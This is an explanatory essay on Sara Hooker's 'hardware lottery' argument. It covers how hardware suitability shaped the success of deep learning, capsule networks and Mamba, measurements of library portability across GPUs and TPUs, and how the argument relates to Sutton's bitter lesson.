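# The hardware lottery: Sara Hooker's argument and what it implies for AI progress

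## What does the hardware lottery essay claim?

A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software researchers have, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker (2020), a computer scientist then at Google Brain, introduced the term in her essay *The Hardware Lottery*. Her main example is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which underlies almost all of today's leading AI systems. Researchers had most of its ingredients by 1989, but the field as a whole took it seriously only after 2012. Hooker attributes much of that delay to computers that were bad at the arithmetic deep learning needs.

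### Neural networks and the chips that run them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, called the non-linearity, to the sum. For example, the rule might replace negative values with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, its weights form a grid of numbers, a matrix W with a million entries, and its output for an input x is f(Wx), where f is the non-linearity. A deep network stacks several layers.

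Training usually starts from random weights. For each training example, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the last layer and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would bring the output closer to the right answer. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly and goes on to the next examples.

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. For the layer above, one example takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions, or about two million FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the usual unit for measuring training computation. Programs normally process a batch of examples together, which turns the list x into a matrix X and the job into one large product, WX. The backward pass needs more matrix products. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) lists the four most-used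 computations in its training code, and three of them are matrix products.

The thousand outputs of a layer do not depend on each other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can calculate them all at once. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, has a few cores that are good at long, varied sequences of instructions. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Chip makers designed GPUs to draw video games. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use them for other purposes by writing kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on one kind of chip. GPUs and Google's TPUs are accelerators, chips that do a narrow set of operations much faster than a CPU. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, suits accelerators well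 because it processes all positions of a training text in parallel.

### From cheap general progress to specialised chips

Hooker gives a historical explanation for why machine learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, even though it strongly influences whose ideas succeed. The first computers each did one job. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of 1958, for example, computed only a single-layer network, so the idea and the machine were developed together. Moore's law ended this practice. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 (Hooker gives 1969) that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. By Hooker's figures, microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010.

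With general-purpose chips improving at that pace, a specialised chip was a poor investment. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the next generation of CPUs could erase its advantage. Algorithm researchers had no influence over what chip makers built, so they sensibly treated the hardware as fixed. Chip designers, software developers and algorithm researchers gradually formed separate communities.

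The essay's title comes from its account of why ideas fail. Hooker borrows the "Anna Karenina principle", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which holds that a breakthrough needs many things to go right and that a single missing one can make it fail. An AI method needs hardware that can run it at a tolerable speed and software that makes it practical to program. When either is missing, a good idea produces the same disappointing results as a bad one, and researchers may well conclude that the idea is at fault.

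Hooker then argues that the problem is getting worse. Transistors no longer deliver dependable gains, models have grown, energy costs have risen, and chip makers have returned to specialised designs. A specialised chip pays for itself only if its purpose still matters after a development cycle of several years, so designers choose operations they are confident will last, most obviously matrix multiplication. This makes mainstream research cheaper and unusual ideas more expensive by comparison. Hooker therefore predicts that the gap between winning and losing ideas will grow. She gives the current example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs poorly on accelerators. Her remedy is to make it cheaper to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithm.

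Yann LeCun (2019) had already made part of this argument in *Deep Learning Hardware*, where he told a conference of chip designers that their products both motivate and limit the ideas that AI researchers allow themselves to pursue. He had spent a decade in a Bell Labs group that built neural network chips. One of his lessons was that specialised hardware does not enable new methods, since the successful chips were the flexible and widely available ones. Hooker added the name "hardware lottery", the argument about missing conditions, and the warning about what specialisation does to ideas outside the mainstream.

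### Superior, or universally superior

The wording of the definition varies by version. In the web version, dated August 2020, Hooker writes that the lucky idea wins "not because the idea is universally superior" to other research directions. The preprint she posted that September and the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021 have only "superior".

Including the word "universally" in the definition changes how much a critic has to deny. Hardly any method is best at everything, so "not universally superior" is true of nearly every winner, including one that beats its rivals on most tasks people care about. Without "universally", the definition is more demanding because it rules out merit as the reason for the win. Hooker's definition would still apply to a method that won because it suited GPUs and also happened to be the best available, since the definition concerns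 only why the method won.

Both wordings presuppose that an idea has some merit apart from the machine it runs on, but Hooker gives no measure of that merit. This matters because researchers nearly always judge methods by what they achieve for a given amount of money or time, which already depends on the hardware.

### Babbage, LISP and the lost decades

Hooker's earliest case is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a machine that could in principle carry out any computation. Babbage never built it, in part because he had difficulty making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered ideas such as the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, once vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar had made electronic computing possible. The case is a better example of an idea arriving too early than of a lottery, since no rival computer design won in Babbage's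 place.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers took a symbolic approach, writing down knowledge as facts and rules from which programs drew inferences. LISP and Prolog, the standard programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, are both well suited to logical expressions. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the available tools easily, while people who wanted to train neural networks worked in low-level languages such as C++. This is a software lottery, in which languages, libraries and compilers have the same effect as hardware.

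Computer scientists created LISP and Prolog largely for symbolic work, so the popularity of symbolic AI also explains the tools. LISP did not itself prevent work on neural networks. LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou began writing a neural network simulator in 1987 with a home-made dialect of LISP as its front end, and later frameworks adopted the simulator's central concept. LeCun complains that researchers in that period had to build their numerical tools from scratch and that many institutions were reluctant to share code. This supports the idea of a software lottery, but one caused more by the lack of shared libraries than by the choice of language.

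Deep learning is the essay's most important example. In Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and combined it with deep convolutional networks, a design for images, in 1989. Wide acceptance came only with the breakthrough of 2012, 49 years after the first of these dates and 23 years after the last. Hooker attributes much of the delay to incompatible hardware, because CPUs could not do matrix multiplication in parallel at the scale deep networks required.

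She illustrates the difference with two experiments. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Some of the network's neurons came to respond selectively to human faces or to cats. Hooker says another team did the same task about a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

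The second figure is too low, though the saving in hardware is still very large once it is corrected. Coates and colleagues used three machines, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of up to 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker's numbers seem to describe one machine, with processors counted as cores.

Hooker leaves out a detail that supports her argument better than the headline comparison does. In the original network, each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, so most entries of the weight matrix were zero. GPU libraries handled such sparse matrices badly, and the team's first attempt reached 300 billion FLOP per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. The team then changed the network to suit the chips, arranging the neurons in blocks that shared the same patch. This turned the computation into many small, dense matrix multiplications and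 raised the speed of the main operations to between about 700 and 890 billion FLOP per second.

### Was hardware really what held deep learning back?

People who took part in this history have endorsed several explanations of the delay that compete with Hooker's. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group won the decisive contest in 2012, gave four reasons, only one of which is about hardware. A University of Waterloo lecture reproduces them: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity.

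There is a good case for the data explanation. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the breakthrough to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was similar in design to the ones LeCun had built in the 1990s but much larger. It had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Lee argues that even with a supercomputer, LeCun would not have had enough images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

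Missing techniques also held researchers back. Hinton and two colleagues showed in 2006 that backpropagation works in deep networks if the initial weights are well chosen. Simpler non-linearities and a method called dropout, which guards against memorising the training data, then made it possible to train networks of about a dozen layers directly. A result from Coates and colleagues hints that more computing power does not necessarily help without new ideas. They also trained a network of 11 billion weights, six times larger than their replication, but its best neurons were slightly worse at picking out faces (86.5 per cent against 88.2) and cats (69.4 against 73.0).

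Too few people may also have been working on neural networks. By the mid-1990s most of the field had moved on to other methods, and from around 2003 Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio ran workshops and summer schools to revive interest. LeCun notes that researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had run convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet, and that the computer vision community largely ignored record-breaking results from such networks. So suitable chips and the right idea coexisted for some years without a boom. Even with a large supply of modern GPUs, researchers in 1995 might still have taken a long time to work out what to train, and how.

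The natural reply on Hooker's behalf is that several conditions can each be necessary. Suppose deep learning needed adequate hardware, data, techniques and effort, and write t for the year in which each became available. The breakthrough then comes at

T = max(t_hardware, t_data, t_techniques, t_effort).

No breakthrough could happen until both the hardware and the data were ready. This follows from the Anna Karenina principle, and Hooker can accept every rival explanation without giving up her own. But the principle does not show which condition mattered most. To say that hardware was a large part of the cause, she needs evidence that it arrived last or that it delayed the other conditions. It probably did not arrive last, at least if usable GPUs are the test, since CUDA came out in 2006 and ImageNet in 2009.

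There is better evidence that slow machines delayed everything else. Le and colleagues observed that researchers routinely shrank their datasets and models so that training would finish in a practical time. Workstations in the 1990s managed about 10 million FLOP per second, and training a simple network to read handwritten characters could take weeks, according to LeCun. People who wait weeks for one result try few techniques, have little use for a million images and are likely to change fields. Hardware is therefore a plausible common cause of the other shortages, which supports the essay better than the formula above does. This evidence doesn't show how much of the delay hardware caused.

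Another difficulty is that Hinton complained about slow computers, while the hardware lottery argument requires that computers were the wrong kind. If all machines were too slow, neural networks just needed more computing power, and waiting would have fixed the problem. Some researchers in the 1980s had roughly the right kind of machine, a parallel computer built by Thinking Machines. A veteran of the company recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that people did use it for neural networks, but that it was thousands of times too slow.

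Still, the kind of chip mattered a lot. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's two GPUs were hundreds of times faster than a CPU. Hooker says microprocessors improved a thousandfold in thirty years, and at that rate even a hundredfold improvement takes twenty years. On a rough reading of these numbers, the general slowness of computers accounts for most of Hinton's factor of a million, but GPUs brought the breakthrough forward by about two decades for anyone without a very large number of CPUs.

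### Three readings of the claim

People can mean quite different things by "the hardware lottery", and evidence for one version does not necessarily support another.

The weak reading of the essay is that hardware affects when an idea succeeds. Hooker says this outright, and her historical cases are mainly evidence for it. The history of deep learning makes this claim hard to dispute, even for someone who thinks data mattered more.

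On the middle reading, hardware affects which ideas researchers explore and which become entrenched. Hooker asserts this too. It is the point of her argument about specialised chips, and her prediction of a growing gap depends on it. Chips favour certain methods, those methods attract users, and the users justify more chips of the same kind. History provides less support for this claim, because deep learning eventually overcame its disadvantage on hardware that Nvidia had designed for games. The claim about entrenchment concerns what happens when such accidents become rarer.

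Hooker raises the strong reading of her argument only as a possibility. On that reading, a better approach than deep learning exists now, and researchers are missing it because they lack the hardware to see its worth. She writes that the field may be in the middle of a hardware lottery and cites differences between neural networks and brains as grounds for suspicion, but she also says she is not trying to convince readers that deep neural networks are the wrong path.

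Later writers have left the question open as well. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, the Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe two ways to interpret the near-universal use of chips built for matrix multiplication. The lottery may be over, since ideas now compete on common equipment and deep learning won by delivering results. Or the uniformity may itself be the largest effect of the lottery, one that nobody will notice until they need a different kind of machine. Hooker's historical examples cannot show which view is right. Babbage's engine and the early neural networks are famous failures only because they later succeeded, and a good idea that never got suitable hardware would look in the record like any other idea that did not work.

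## How does hardware favour some ideas, and has the effect been measured?

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. A program therefore gets close to the chip's full speed only if it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. Some machine learning methods naturally do this and others don't, which is one of the main ways hardware favours particular ideas.

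### Operations per byte

Take two n×n matrices whose entries occupy 2 bytes each. Multiplying them takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the result needs n multiplications and almost as many additions. If the chip reads both inputs once and writes the result once, it moves three matrices of 2n² bytes, or 6n² bytes in all. The ratio is

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte,

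which is about 1,365 for n = 4,096. Adding the same two matrices moves just as many bytes but takes only n² operations. That is one operation for every 6 bytes, however large the matrices are.

Now suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations and move 3 trillion bytes per second, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100. The fastest it can run a given operation is

speed = min(peak speed, bytes per second × operations per byte).

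The chip needs about 333 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. The large multiplication is well above that, so it can in principle run at full speed. The addition reaches at most 0.5 trillion operations per second, or 0.05% of the peak, and more arithmetic units would not help. Small multiplications are also limited. By the same formula, multiplying two 16×16 matrices can reach at most 1.6% of the peak.

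Language models run into both limits. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the main constraint is arithmetic when a model processes a prompt and memory speed when it writes a reply. A model can process all the words of a prompt together, so it uses each weight many times after fetching it. It writes a reply one piece at a time, so for a single user each 2-byte weight takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per fetch. That is about one operation per byte, and the H100-like chip runs at 0.3% of its peak. Training a Transformer resembles processing a prompt, whereas older recurrent networks such as the LSTM had to work through a text step by step.

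Newer chips have the same imbalance. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained language models. By their figures, its revised version can perform 13,400 trillion operations on 4-bit numbers and move 15.4 trillion bytes per second. It therefore needs about 870 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, even though each byte now holds two numbers.

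Shape matters as well as size. Accelerators multiply matrices on a fixed grid of arithmetic units. If the grid is 128 units wide and the matrix is 130 wide, the chip needs a second pass that leaves nearly all of the grid idle. Shan and colleagues note that TPUs and some other accelerators have very large grids, which can waste capacity when a matrix's dimensions don't fit the grid evenly.

### A toy lottery

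A made-up example shows how this could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Ideas A and B reach the same accuracy, but B needs only half as many operations. A consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and runs at 50% utilisation, or half of the chip's peak speed. B runs at 5%. Training time is

time = operations / (peak speed × utilisation).

If the chip's peak is one operation per second, A needs 100 operations at 50% utilisation and takes 100 / 0.5 = 200 seconds. B needs 50 operations at 5% utilisation and takes 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 seconds. B takes five times as long, so it looks much worse when people compare the two by time or cost. At equal utilisation, B would take half as long as A. It would match A's 200 seconds if its utilisation rose to 25%.

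Whether B is unlucky depends on why its utilisation is low. If nobody has written a good kernel for it, a skilled programmer might be able to write one in weeks. If it needs a chip with a different balance of arithmetic and memory, developing one takes years and a lot of money. If B has to move so much data that it would be slow on any chip anyone could build, it is hard to call the result a lottery. Moving data takes time and energy on every machine, so in that case the number of operations was a poor measure of B's merit.

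### Capsule networks

Hooker's main present-day example is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. A capsule network groups neurons into small bundles. In one of its unusual steps, "routing by agreement", the bundles in one layer repeatedly adjust how strongly they feed each bundle in the next.

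Paul Barham and Michael Isard examined how hard such networks are to train in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). As Hooker summarises their findings, the operations run reasonably well on CPUs, but performance falls sharply on GPUs and TPUs. Barham and Isard blame software at least as much as chips. System builders focus on large, inflexible kernels for established operations, so a researcher with a new operation has to assemble it from existing kernels that don't suit it.

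So capsule networks are at a disadvantage because they are unusual, and better kernels might remove some of it. Hooker takes no position on whether they would beat convolutional networks without that disadvantage.

### Measuring the cost of switching chips

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues tried to measure this kind of penalty across many operations. They studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three libraries that researchers use to write machine learning programs and that are supposed to work on different kinds of chip.

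Each library offers about 1,100 to 2,900 functions, such as sorting a list or applying a convolution. The team ranked the functions by how often they appear in a large collection of public code, then took the 20 most used and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions it could not test, it had 63 for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. It adapted the libraries' own tests and ran them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google v3-8 TPU. It counted a function as a partial failure if it failed some of its tests and as a complete failure if it did not run.

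| Library | Partial or complete failures on the GPU | Partial or complete failures on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The team could compare speeds for 43 of the PyTorch functions. All of them ran slower on the TPU, and 81.4% were more than ten times slower.

The JAX results help explain these numbers. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 91.8% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. The TPU was the same in both cases, so much of PyTorch's trouble must have come from its software. The most common reason for failure across the three libraries was that nobody had written the necessary kernel.

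The slowdown varied enormously between functions. A PyTorch convolution, a close relative of matrix multiplication, took about 1.5 times as long on the TPU. A sorting function took about 6,000 times as long, 948 milliseconds against 0.16, which would have put a researcher whose idea depends on sorting at a severe disadvantage.

One result fits less well with Hooker's argument. On the TPU, 46% of the top 20 PyTorch functions failed, slightly more than the 44% for the whole sample. If developers gave the most popular operations the best support, failures should have been concentrated among rarely used functions. Popular functions are not the same as popular research ideas, but this is some evidence that poor portability affected mainstream users too.

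The measured slowdowns are probably larger than they would be in real training. The tests finish quickly, so fixed delays such as preparing a kernel or copying data to the TPU take up much of the measured time, while a long training run spreads them out. The tests also used a 2022 version of PyTorch. More fundamentally, Mince and colleagues measured how hard it is to switch chips. Their data do not show whether anyone abandoned a promising method because of that difficulty, as the claim that hardware steers research requires.

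Portability was still a problem in late 2025, when Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that each new family of models on its own chip still required new kernels and special optimisation. But this work has become much faster. With AI writing code, OpenAI's team took less than two months to get high performance from three openly available models that it hadn't originally planned to run on the chip. These reports concern whole models, so we can't tell from them how far the 44% failure rate has fallen.

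### Changing the idea to suit the chip

Researchers can also change an idea that fits the hardware poorly. Coates and colleagues did this in 2013 by rearranging their network into dense blocks, and Mamba is a more recent example.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023 as a rival to the Transformer. A Transformer compares each word of a text with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the summary h at each step t by

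h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the new input, A_t controls how much of the old summary to keep and B_t controls how much of the input to add. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The first version calculated these updates with element-by-element arithmetic, which could not use the GPU's matrix units. On Nvidia's A100, those units perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with about 19 trillion for ordinary arithmetic.

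Dao and Gu redesigned Mamba as Mamba-2 in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024). In the original, A_t could shrink each component of the summary by a different amount, whereas Mamba-2 uses a single number to scale all the components within a large block. With this restriction, the model can cut the text into chunks, process each chunk mainly by matrix multiplication and pass only the summary from one chunk to the next. The new core layer ran two to eight times faster than the old one, and Dao and Gu could use a much larger summary.

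By the start of 2026 Mamba layers were in commercial use, mostly combined with the Transformer's attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of October 2025 include versions with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models of December 2025 also mix the two. The idea did poorly on GPUs at first, and Dao and Gu would have had much less reason to choose its later form on a machine without matrix units.

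This kind of adaptation makes the hardware's influence harder to see. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers collectively fit their algorithms to the available chips without planning to. If so, counting the ideas that fail on GPUs would miss part of the effect, because researchers have already adapted many successful ideas to suit GPUs.

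### Is it getting cheaper to try something different?

Hooker suggests several ways to make exploration easier. She wants sustained public and private funding for chips with no immediate market. She also mentions reconfigurable chips, whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, but admits that they are painful to program. In the shorter term she has more hope for software: specialised languages that work on many chips, programs that tune themselves to the hardware, and tools that show researchers how an algorithm uses a chip.

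The software side has changed the most since Hooker wrote her paper. Kernels for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can take about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code, according to Shan and colleagues. When OpenAI wanted to test a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it had no kernels for that model's form of attention. Its coding system, Codex, wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of another model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

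This is a big change for anyone whose idea lacks only a good kernel. All the models in these tests were Transformers, though, and the AI had plenty of earlier work on Transformers to draw on. Testing the same system on capsule networks, or on something nobody has tried before, would be more informative. Better kernels also can't overcome the limit set by operations per byte. They can avoid unnecessary memory reads and writes, for example by combining an addition with the multiplication before it, but a large matrix addition on its own would still run at 0.05% of the peak.

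Building a different chip has probably become more expensive, at least if it has to compete with the best accelerators. Hooker gave figures of $30 million to $80 million and two to three years for developing a chip. In February 2025 Reuters cited industry sources who said a single version of a chip for a large AI programme could cost up to $500 million, or perhaps twice that with the software and surrounding equipment. The two estimates may not cover the same kind of chip or the same costs, so they don't give an exact rate of increase.

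Development times are less clear. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* still gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, partly thanks to its own AI models. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring in mid-2024 and get about 16 months. OpenAI planned to begin using the chip at the end of 2026, about two and a half years after that hiring, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the output at the end of 2027. AI seems to have shortened the design stage a lot, but getting from a new team to a usable supply of chips still takes about as long as Hooker estimated.

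OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had also reduced the area of the chip's matrix unit by 10%. In November 2026 OpenAI described applying the same approach to hardware from AMD. If such tools become widely available, smaller groups might be able to design unusual chips, but so far the leading examples come from wealthy companies.

Those companies are mostly betting on the same kind of model. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for running language models, and the start-up Etched has developed a chip specifically for Transformers. As All About Circuits explains, a chip tuned to Transformers gets higher utilisation because it devotes no area or power to features that Transformers never use. Another method might need those features. Jalapeño also does little for new training methods. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design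 it for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia.

Chip makers do have a commercial reason to allow for moderate changes in model design, but much less reason to prepare for a method with no users. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that AI models change every few months while chip designs have to last for years, so a chip that fits today's models too closely may soon be out of date. OpenAI seems to have taken this risk seriously with Jalapeño, which Shan and colleagues describe as a general chip for running AI models, with matrix units that handle small and awkward shapes better than a TPU does. OpenAI's engineers also got it to run the video game Doom and a simulation of flowing liquid.

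Specialised machines can still be built for unusual computations if somebody is willing to pay. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of Anton, a 2008 computer for scientific simulation that was about 500 times faster than ordinary hardware at its task. Aifer and colleagues want to go further and design algorithms together with chips that use the physical behaviour of circuits to do part of the calculation. Several of them work for Normal Computing, which develops such chips, so they have a stake in the idea. They also explain that a new chip may disappoint because it speeds up only part of a program. If that part takes up a fraction x of the running time, the whole program can become at most 1/(1 − x) times faster. When the fraction is 80%, the limit is five times, even if the chip does its part instantly.

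Trying a different idea is probably much cheaper than it was in 2020 if the idea can run well on existing chips, but probably more expensive if it needs a new one. However, Hooker's prediction is about the gap between favoured and neglected ideas, and AI-written kernels speed up both. In the toy example, doubling the utilisation of both A and B would leave B five times slower. B catches up only if its kernels improve more than A's, which is plausible because experts have spent years on matrix multiplication and may have spent no time on B.

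## Does the bitter lesson answer the hardware lottery?

About a year and a half before Hooker's essay, Rich Sutton published a different explanation of why some AI methods succeed. Sutton, who later received the Turing Award, works on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), his main conclusion from 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit growing computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge.

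His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. On a computer of fixed speed, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, and this always helps at first. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The built-in knowledge then complicates the program and makes the extra power harder to use. Progress levels off until somebody succeeds with an approach that relies on more computation instead.

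Sutton gives four cases. In 1997 a program that searched through huge numbers of moves beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Vision researchers once looked for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks have little built in beyond convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering things rather than their own discoveries. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

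If this is the whole story, deep learning won because it could use more computation than its rivals, and it did not need luck.

### Which computation got cheaper?

Hooker agrees that computation matters a great deal. But Sutton treats it as a single quantity whose price falls, while she asks which operations hardware has made efficient. In 2020 she cited Sutton when describing an open debate about how much future algorithms will differ from deep neural networks. She wrote that betting heavily on specialised chips makes sense for people who expect breakthroughs to come from giving such networks ever more data and computation.

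Sutton's first example, computer chess, shows why the kind of computation matters, because search won partly through hardware built for the task. He writes that the winning program had "special hardware and software". Hooker also mentions computer chess, as a rare task for which companies would pay for specialised machines, because beating a human champion brought prestige.

A made-up calculation shows how both essays could be right. Let C be the computation researchers can afford, with today's amount as 1. Method A suits the available chips, and its error falls as C^−0.05. Method B makes better use of extra computation, with an exponent of −0.06, but runs ten times less efficiently and so gets only C/10. The two are level when

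C^−0.05 = (C/10)^−0.06, which gives C = 10^6.

Without the handicap, B would take the lead as soon as C rose above 1. With it, B starts with about 15% more errors and catches up only after C has grown a millionfold. If C doubles every year, that takes 20 years, and a hundredfold handicap would make it 40. Sutton is right about the long run here, but for two decades researchers who ran a fair test on the available chips would conclude that they should drop B. If further specialisation increases B's handicap by half with every tenfold rise in C, B never catches up.

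More computation also doesn't automatically improve a method. In MIT's *Q&A* on computing power and innovation, the economist Neil Thompson says that weather forecasters now use about a trillion times more computation than they once did, but that users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of it. Sutton's general methods need the same kind of work, because they succeed by scaling on existing hardware, and somebody often has to adapt them to it first.

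Chess is a later example. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how Leela, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing on a huge scale, became the best in the world. The team behind Stockfish, a conventional search program, then used Leela's techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller. With this network, Stockfish made better use of its hardware, looked further ahead and beat Leela. The result is consistent with Sutton's argument, since Stockfish also relies on search and learning, but it contradicts a reading of the bitter lesson in which the larger network wins.

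### Was the outcome arbitrary?

Some of Hooker's critics deny that chance had much to do with deep learning's success. They argue that brains and deep networks work on the same principles, since both are large, fairly unstructured networks that learn mainly by predicting what comes next. They attribute the differences between the two to hardware.

A brain runs on about 20 watts and must learn from experiences one at a time. Sparse connections and slow signals suit those limits. A GPU can draw hundreds of watts and process large batches of examples, and big, dense matrices suit its slow memory. That slowness also has physical causes, because memory placed close to the arithmetic units takes up valuable space on the chip. Deep learning would then be the form that intelligence takes on this kind of machine, rather than a lucky accident.

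This argument gives luck a smaller role, but it depends on resemblances between brains and networks that nobody has fully explained. It also supports much of Hooker's case. If each kind of hardware has its own best methods, then brain-like chips, which keep memory and arithmetic in the same place, have a family of methods that researchers have barely explored. Today's methods may therefore dominate for good physical reasons without being the best available.

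In their SIGARCH post, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also argue for a common platform on practical grounds because gains compound when everyone improves the same kind of machine. A researcher who can rewrite a problem as a chain of matrix multiplications immediately benefits from decades of work on compilers and chips.

But only ideas that researchers can rewrite in this way benefit, and nobody has shown that this is possible for every aspect of intelligence. Unusual hardware also lacks users because nobody supports it, and nobody supports it because it lacks users. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg warn that relying on one approach is efficient but brittle, since a fundamental limit of that approach could stall the whole field. They would rather make successful accelerators more general, as Nvidia did with its graphics chips. They consider hardware too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches.

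That test may be too easy to pass. OpenAI's engineers got Doom to run on a chip built for language models, but a new method has to run well enough to compete. In the calculation above, B runs on the available chips from the first day and still loses for 20 years.

### Superior by what measure?

Let V(i, h) be the best result that idea i can give for a fixed budget on hardware h, and let h₀ be the hardware that exists. One way to make the lottery precise is to say that A has won it against B when

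V(A, h₀) > V(B, h₀), but max_h V(B, h) > max_h V(A, h).

Idea A does better than idea B on today's machines, but B would do better if each ran on the machine that suited it best. Researchers can measure the first comparison, but the second depends on which machines we consider. If we ignore the cost of developing them, every idea gets its ideal machine. Counting that cost favors ideas that have already attracted investment, so the comparison again reflects accidents of history.

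Simpler measures also have problems. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that a method's FLOP count is the same on any hardware. But the count leaves out data movement, which every machine has to do. The number of training examples a method needs is also independent of the chip, but a method that needs very few could still be too slow to be useful.

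Hooker admitted in 2020 that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She ended by calling for easier ways to quantify what the field gives up by settling for the tools it has.

Some versions of her claim are still testable. The weak reading, that hardware affects when ideas succeed, would be doubtful if ideas that fit the machines badly caught on as quickly as ideas that fit them well. The middle reading, about exploration and entrenchment, implies that unusual ideas should catch on more often now that AI has made kernels easier to write. If researchers stick to the same designs even when the alternatives are no harder to try, something other than hardware is holding them back. The strong reading, that a better approach already exists, is the hardest to refute. Repeated failures on machines designed for the alternatives would count against it, but a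 defender could always propose another machine.

Sutton's argument has a similar weakness, because "the long run" has no date. A field in which hand-built knowledge stayed ahead while computation grew many thousandfold would be evidence against him. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that researchers can test the claim that error falls as a power of computation, but not the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when.

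### Hooker's later case against scale

Hooker challenged Sutton directly in her 2024 essay, which criticized regulation based on training compute. A White House order and the EU's AI Act singled out models for extra scrutiny if their training took more than 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP respectively. To judge those thresholds, she had to ask whether more computation reliably makes a model more capable.

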